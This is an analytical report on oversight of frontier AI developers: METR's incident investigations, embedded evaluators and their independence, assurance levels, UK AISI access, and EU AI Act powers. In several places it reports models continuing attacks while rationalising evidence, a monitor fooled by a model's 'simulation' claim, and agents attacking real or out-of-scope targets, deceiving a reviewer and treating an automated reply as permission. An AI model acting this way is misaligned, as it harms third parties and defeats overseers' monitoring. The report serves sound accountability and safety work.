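Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that caught half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude was also judging transcripts of Claude, so the earlier worry that an auditor and a developer might make the same mistakes applies here.

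An outside investigator would struggle to check the result by random sampling. If METR read 3,000 of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag and found no incident, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand contained one. With some 472 million such transcripts, there could still be up to about 472,000 incidents. There are probably few or none, but the sample couldn't show that. METR would do better to test the search with planted cases and, since all four incidents came from one outside partner's tests, to ask staff which other evaluations that partner had built.

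Anthropic's interpretation of the first three incidents also changed. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly stated that the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought that what the models wrote was not enough to support so strong a claim. Its staff had restarted the models at various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When staff made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

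The company tested its AI monitors on the same incidents. A new monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. Sol's charitable summaries at OpenAI look like a similar failure, in which an AI model reviewing another model's reasoning gave too much weight to that model's own account.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone who doubts the company's reading of the worst incident can examine the evidence. This isn't possible with the thirty extracts from OpenAI.

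### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic, as the company described it on 9 September, is much broader than the one with OpenAI. It covers all four incidents and includes transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

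| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | One attack by about 700 agents | Four incidents across seven runs, with one agent in each run |
| Time agreed at the start | Two days, later extended to six | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later | Access extends beyond the period of the incidents |
| Employees | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Staff may share confidential information |
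| METR's findings | Published on 26 August | Apparently none published by early November |

Access to earlier and later transcripts could let METR investigate whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, which the OpenAI agreement excluded. The workload should also be more manageable, because the seven runs lasted only about 10 to 34 hours each. People could study the key parts closely and use AI models mainly to search the wider records. Confidential conversations with staff might show how the first scan missed a batch, although permission to talk doesn't guarantee that many people will; METR's 2025 review of Anthropic included only one interview.

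METR will start with Anthropic's own detailed assessment, whereas it had no such assessment in OpenAI's case. This saves time, but it also means METR will see the company's explanation before reaching its own. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less, so METR may be able to judge that one more independently.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November, and METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by then. The next day it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most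 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The incident transcripts may contain less of this sensitive information, but broad access for METR will not necessarily lead to a detailed public report.

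## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

During the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers had to ask OpenAI's staff for every dataset and wait for an invitation before each return visit. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for months and look things up themselves. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team that would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

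Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants do, and the bank can't send them away, whereas an AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them.

### What the companies have signed

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord doesn't specify how such reviews should work, so a company could perhaps satisfy the clause with a few days of outside testing. Amodei and Altman had promised considerably more than the accord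 requires.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements as of early December, based on that post and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

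| Evaluator | Developer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Anthropic | Announced in September, still at an early stage in October |
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access since October |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers |
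| METR | OpenAI | Study of misbehaviour in one large training run; a second study, of monitoring, is only provisionally agreed |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with an eight-week follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

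Only METR's team at Anthropic clearly has something like the access that the two chief executives promised. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the letter also argues embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

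The letter is not binding. If one evaluator refuses bad terms, a developer can look for another, though the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, few of which can do this work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a standard with questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. In its answers for OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio disclosed that it got four of the five business days of testing OpenAI had agreed to. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Readers can give the result less weight because of the disclosure, although it didn't get SecureBio more time.

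### How close the access is to an employee's

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

These exclusions could matter a lot for some questions. Without customer data, the team can't see for itself how people misuse Claude. Privileged information may include the company's discussions with its lawyers after an incident, and a company that wanted to hide something could involve a lawyer more often. In its spring report on four companies, METR had used information about the models' architecture to conclude that the models couldn't reason through many steps without writing them down. To reach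 that conclusion about a new model, an evaluator who can't see the architecture would need to run experiments or rely on what the company says.

OpenAI says it offers its evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. But evaluators get only what they and OpenAI agree each study needs, and they have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat. Evaluators who could read informal messages might find an engineer's doubts about a test, or learn of a problem that nobody thought to mention.

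In 2025, METR had to assume that OpenAI was telling the truth when it said that training had put no direct pressure on a model to hide misaligned reasoning. Apollo's study could check some of what METR took on trust, because Apollo will see selected training data and records of changes OpenAI made during training. It will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

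METR has more freedom within a narrower subject. It can set its own priorities and keep revising its searches, but only for OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

None of the four studies at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out. Amodei's pledge put that job first. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack described how managers had missed the importance of earlier warnings. An evaluator who examined only the models would probably not discover that kind of failure.

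### Observers and work for rival companies

Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in October that the companies worried about evaluators taking trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer could make it harder to copy secrets, but could also see which records the evaluators open and which suspicions they are pursuing, and employees might be less candid with a colleague in the room. A developer could instead log the evaluators' sessions and have a separate security team review them, which would at least keep interviews private.

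Another measure was to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but a ban on whole organisations would make it harder for one organisation to apply the same questions to several developers, as METR did in its report on four companies. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team embedded at Anthropic is kept separate from its METR colleagues, and that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other firms. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the six evaluators can't freely ask colleagues whether they have seen a similar strange result. Brundage and colleagues had suggested something similar in January, with part of an audit team seeing the most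 sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the separation works, Anthropic has less reason to withhold the architecture.

### Choosing and paying Faculty

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty would test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

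Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company cited the urgency of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Gujarat used its central pool together with random assignment and rechecks, so a pool would solve only part of Faculty's problem if Anthropic still chose the evaluator.

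Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its evaluation work, even if a government paid for the evaluation. The evaluators' letter would rule out such an arrangement. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

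In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Faculty meets that test depends partly on whether one counts Faculty alone or all of Accenture, which could more easily survive losing a client. A large consulting firm can also hire faster than a small non-profit, and Accenture knows how businesses use AI. These are good reasons to use Faculty for some of the work, but they don't make its assessment of Anthropic independent.

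Anthropic has also discussed pilots with METR and other non-profits that would use their own money, according to CNBC (2026). METR can afford this better than most. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Because donors fund METR, it has no fee to lose, but it still depends on the companies in other ways. METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

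SE Gyges thinks these ties would force METR's staff to withdraw under the legal standard for financial auditors. That may be true, but applying such a rule now would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A more practical rule might bar evaluators from assessing a company to which they have close personal ties, as METR could do under its new conflict-of-interest policy.

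OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI could use this power to keep a critic off the team while the report still carried the evaluator's name. Goodfire's role is barely an audit, since the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

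### Who approves the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

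Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Faculty is presumably a new evaluator for Anthropic, which would mean that Anthropic chooses it, pays it and approves what it publishes.

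A week after the reported change, Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

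Giving new evaluators narrower access at first protects Anthropic while it learns whether it can trust them. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable during that review. An independent panel, rather than Anthropic, could decide whether evaluators get more access and freedom to publish.

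METR's two reports of 5 November give some idea of what readers can expect from the third tier, because METR had deep access and could publish its conclusions subject to Anthropic's redactions. The study behind them began before the September pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

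Reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report changed what METR could say about it. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement fairly summarized the best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

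That difference affected METR's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Unreleased models also changed the estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and only someone with access to the internal scores could have included them. With only the public models, progress could look steady apart from one jump. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), adding the newest internal models raised the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

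Anthropic's heavy redactions prevent readers from checking much of this. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might read the same material differently. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that speeding up other developers would also increase the danger. That is a serious argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from everybody. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

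OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which records matter and what they leave out. Boero reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team. METR's fifteen or so interviews this autumn are a big improvement on the single interview in its 2025 review, but a company of thousands could easily have important disagreements that fifteen people don't know about.

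OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because one employee can be mistaken and a published remark may look like the company's official position. The rule could also produce a clear statement that OpenAI is accountable for. But to ask for an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what an employee said, and in a small team that may reveal who said it. An employee who knows something awkward might therefore stay quiet.

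Employees have a recent reason to be careful. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. All three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to thezvi.

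Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared, with whom and under which rules. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while trying to help an evaluator. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, the dismissals could make employees more cautious whatever the reason for them, because people who aren't sure what they're allowed to share are safest saying nothing.

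After the November agreements, all three criticised OpenAI for retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that during his last week there, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after Altman's public promise.

Employees have limited protection when they talk to a private evaluator. In May 2024, OpenAI removed contract clauses that required departing staff to keep silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, as Altman later confirmed in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This removed a financial threat against former staff but didn't permit current staff to share confidential information. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or to responsible people inside the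 company, which is different from answering an evaluator's questions. Staff who help evaluators therefore depend largely on the company's permission. A developer could make that permission safer to use by writing down what employees may share, letting evaluators hold private interviews, and promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake about the limits.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

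An evaluator working inside an AI company may still be able to conclude very little. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the evaluators helped design the scale.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
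|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mostly whether a particular system has the properties claimed | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines systems, processes and risks more fully | More about the whole company, but can't fully rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
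| AAL-4 | Can verify enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

SecureBio's four days with Astra qualify as AAL-1 at best. Apollo's and Transluce's studies at OpenAI also seem closest to AAL-1, because they concentrate on selected models and tests and rely on OpenAI to choose much of the evidence, although both will see things outsiders rarely see. METR's study at OpenAI covers a single training run. Goodfire's work doesn't really fit the scale, because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models.

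METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The November study already had some features of that level, including private documents, unreleased models and interviews, but it covered only one question. The embedded team would more clearly reach AAL-2 if it also examined security, incident handling and how managers make safety decisions. Faculty's access can't be assessed in the same way because too little information about it is public.

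None of these arrangements is close to AAL-4. An evaluator with an employee's account can see the systems open to that account, but a company determined to deceive could keep a model or a conversation elsewhere. The levels don't directly measure independence. Faculty could get access good enough for AAL-2 and still have a financial reason to write a gentle report, so readers need to know both how much access an evaluator had and how independent it was.

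### A few insiders or many outsiders

Six people can't read everything a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up. Large banks, he says, have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The shortage of evaluators makes this hard to fix. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 of them.

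Developers could instead give many evaluators more limited access. This would bring in more kinds of expertise, expose fewer secrets to each evaluator, and make it harder for a company to keep them all friendly. But adding evaluators doesn't help with problems that none of them can see.

In an invented example, half of a developer's problems show up in tests of its public models and the other half appear only in internal records. Five outside teams each independently find 20% of the first kind. Together they find 67% of those problems (1 − 0.8⁵) and none of the second kind, which makes 34% of the total. One embedded team finds 60% of both kinds. However, if it reports only half of what it finds because it fears losing access, the public learns of 30%, slightly less than from the outside teams. Using both approaches would reveal about 73% of the problems if the embedded team reported everything.

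Assuming that the outside teams' results are independent overstates how much they would find, because teams that use the same interface and similar tests will often miss the same things. Outside teams can still give the embedded team a reason to be candid, because people will ask questions if outsiders find a serious problem that the embedded team should have seen and didn't report.

OpenAI has signed up more evaluators than Anthropic has working inside its systems, but each is studying a different subject, so they will do little to check one another's work. If Apollo wrongly concludes that training gave models no incentive for subversion, Transluce's review of alignment tests may not reveal the mistake. Having two evaluators separately examine some of the same evidence would cost more and produce fewer reports, but it would show how often they disagree.

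## Access by consent and access by law: the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

METR, Apollo and the other evaluators working inside AI companies are private organisations, so they can examine only what a developer permits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department but is in much the same position, because no British law obliges a developer to show it a model. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The two bodies deal with many of the same companies, so voluntary and compulsory access can be compared, although AISI had almost three years' head start.

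### How AISI negotiates access

AISI makes voluntary agreements with individual developers. It lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under such agreements, AISI usually gets models before release.

In October 2024, AISI described what an outside evaluator needs from a developer:

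- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for release, with the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model through an interface
- regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and the results of the developer's own tests
- enough time to run the tests, check their quality and report back before release, perhaps by doing most of the work on an earlier version that closely resembles the final one
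- privacy for its tests, such as a guarantee that the developer won't log them, and a way to explain results without revealing its full methods.

The developer's own results help AISI check its own testing. If a model scores much lower on a hacking test when AISI runs it than when the developer does, AISI has probably failed to get the model's best performance and can ask how the developer got the higher score.

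AISI can't insist on any of this, but it has obtained a good deal, including two kinds of access that a tester with only a customer's account would not have. As a "trusted testing partner", in the words of its *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off the classifiers (filters) that developers use to block hacking requests. It has also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier developers run internally, and it published early lessons from that work in July 2026.

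### Hiring people who can run the tests

A government body has to compete for staff with the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. It moved quickly, and by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. By May its technical team had more than 30 researchers, and AISI had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the leading developers.

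AISI's budget helps it recruit. Mint's *AI oversight* puts that budget at about £66 million a year and calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The chance to study unreleased models from several competing companies probably also attracts recruits, because no developer can offer that to its own staff. If so, losing access would also make it harder to recruit. Specialists who come from industry may share some of the industry's assumptions, as the evidence on other inspectors suggested, but AISI could hardly do this work without them.

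Permanent staff can also prepare tests that take longer to build than most access periods last. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Although its forecast was wrong, AISI had the test ready when the model arrived. The models' cyber safeguards were off, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do.

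### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

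AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI informed it on 3 August. AISI therefore knew what the model had done before OpenAI did, although developers usually know more about their models than outside testers do.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, and most of the actions came from one long sequence of activity by a single agent.

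Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued that the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" because AISI's set-up combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led an agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it. The runs are good evidence that these models can deceive real people without being told to, but weak evidence of how likely they are to do it under ordinary conditions.

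The incident also put AISI in the position of a developer, because it had run the agents, held the logs, and wrote the account of what went wrong. OpenAI's description adds details about Sol, but it relies on AISI's investigation and so isn't independent confirmation. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, though the two organisations had not yet settled the review's scope.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review is reasonable after such an incident, but it also shows that the developer decides how freely AISI can test.

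### Testing GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

AISI ran its next test of this kind entirely in simulation, so that nothing an agent did could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes using a program called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole test environment. AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off the filters to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

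According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-bounds software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

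Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only the final actions could have concluded that the model had misunderstood, so testers needed to see some of its reasoning to make this finding.

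AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have detected that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently. The simulation removed the danger of the July runs but was less realistic. AISI had also designed the test around earlier incidents, and it acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

The report came out on 28 September, after Astra's release. It could inform OpenAI, other governments and customers, but AISI had no power to delay the release while anyone considered the results.

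### When a developer says no

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access.

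Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

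Seventeen days is short for a dispute between governments, but outside evaluators had only a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models came out on 22 September, just before Politico's report. If AISI had to wait until October to examine them, it was too late to influence their release.

AISI has few options when a developer refuses or delays access. It can't fine the company, demand its documents or postpone a launch. It can test a released model as a customer, but only with the filters on, and even that wasn't possible with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners. It can also tell ministers and Parliament, which at least lets the public know that a test didn't happen. Only legislation could give it more power. AISI doesn't seem eager to become a regulator. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI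 development* (2026), which it published, states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

A British law might not have solved the problem in September, because the US government apparently caused at least part of it. A developer that received contradictory orders from London and Washington would have to choose between them. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The EU can offer or withhold a much larger market, but American developers could face the same conflict there.

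### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market got a transition period. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Three articles of the Act are central to what the Commission can find out.

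| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that the Act requires, and any other information needed to check compliance | At any time, if it states the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code | If information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
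| 101 | Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules, ignores a request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation |

The Commission normally starts with documents when it checks compliance. If they aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand, for example about its internal tests. AISI, by contrast, usually tests a model before release without first needing a reason for concern.

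On paper, Article 92 allows deep access, including to source code, which outside evaluators rarely see. The article doesn't list weights, activations or stored transcripts. Presumably its wording about other "appropriate technical means" could cover them, but a developer could dispute that.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. But the same maximum applies to refusing access and to the breach that access might reveal, so a developer that expects an evaluation to go very badly might lose little more in fines by refusing it. The Commission's stronger threat is that it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

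Much of this may not apply to models that companies use only internally. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable how this exemption applies to a model like OpenAI's internal research model, which broke into another company's systems although the public never used it. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

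### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that it does.

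The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer assessing the risks of a model with systemic risk to have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while so few organisations can do the work, but developers may keep using the shortage as an excuse.

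After release, the developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the access AISI asked for in 2024. The developer may provide it through an interface, on its premises or by other means, "as appropriate".

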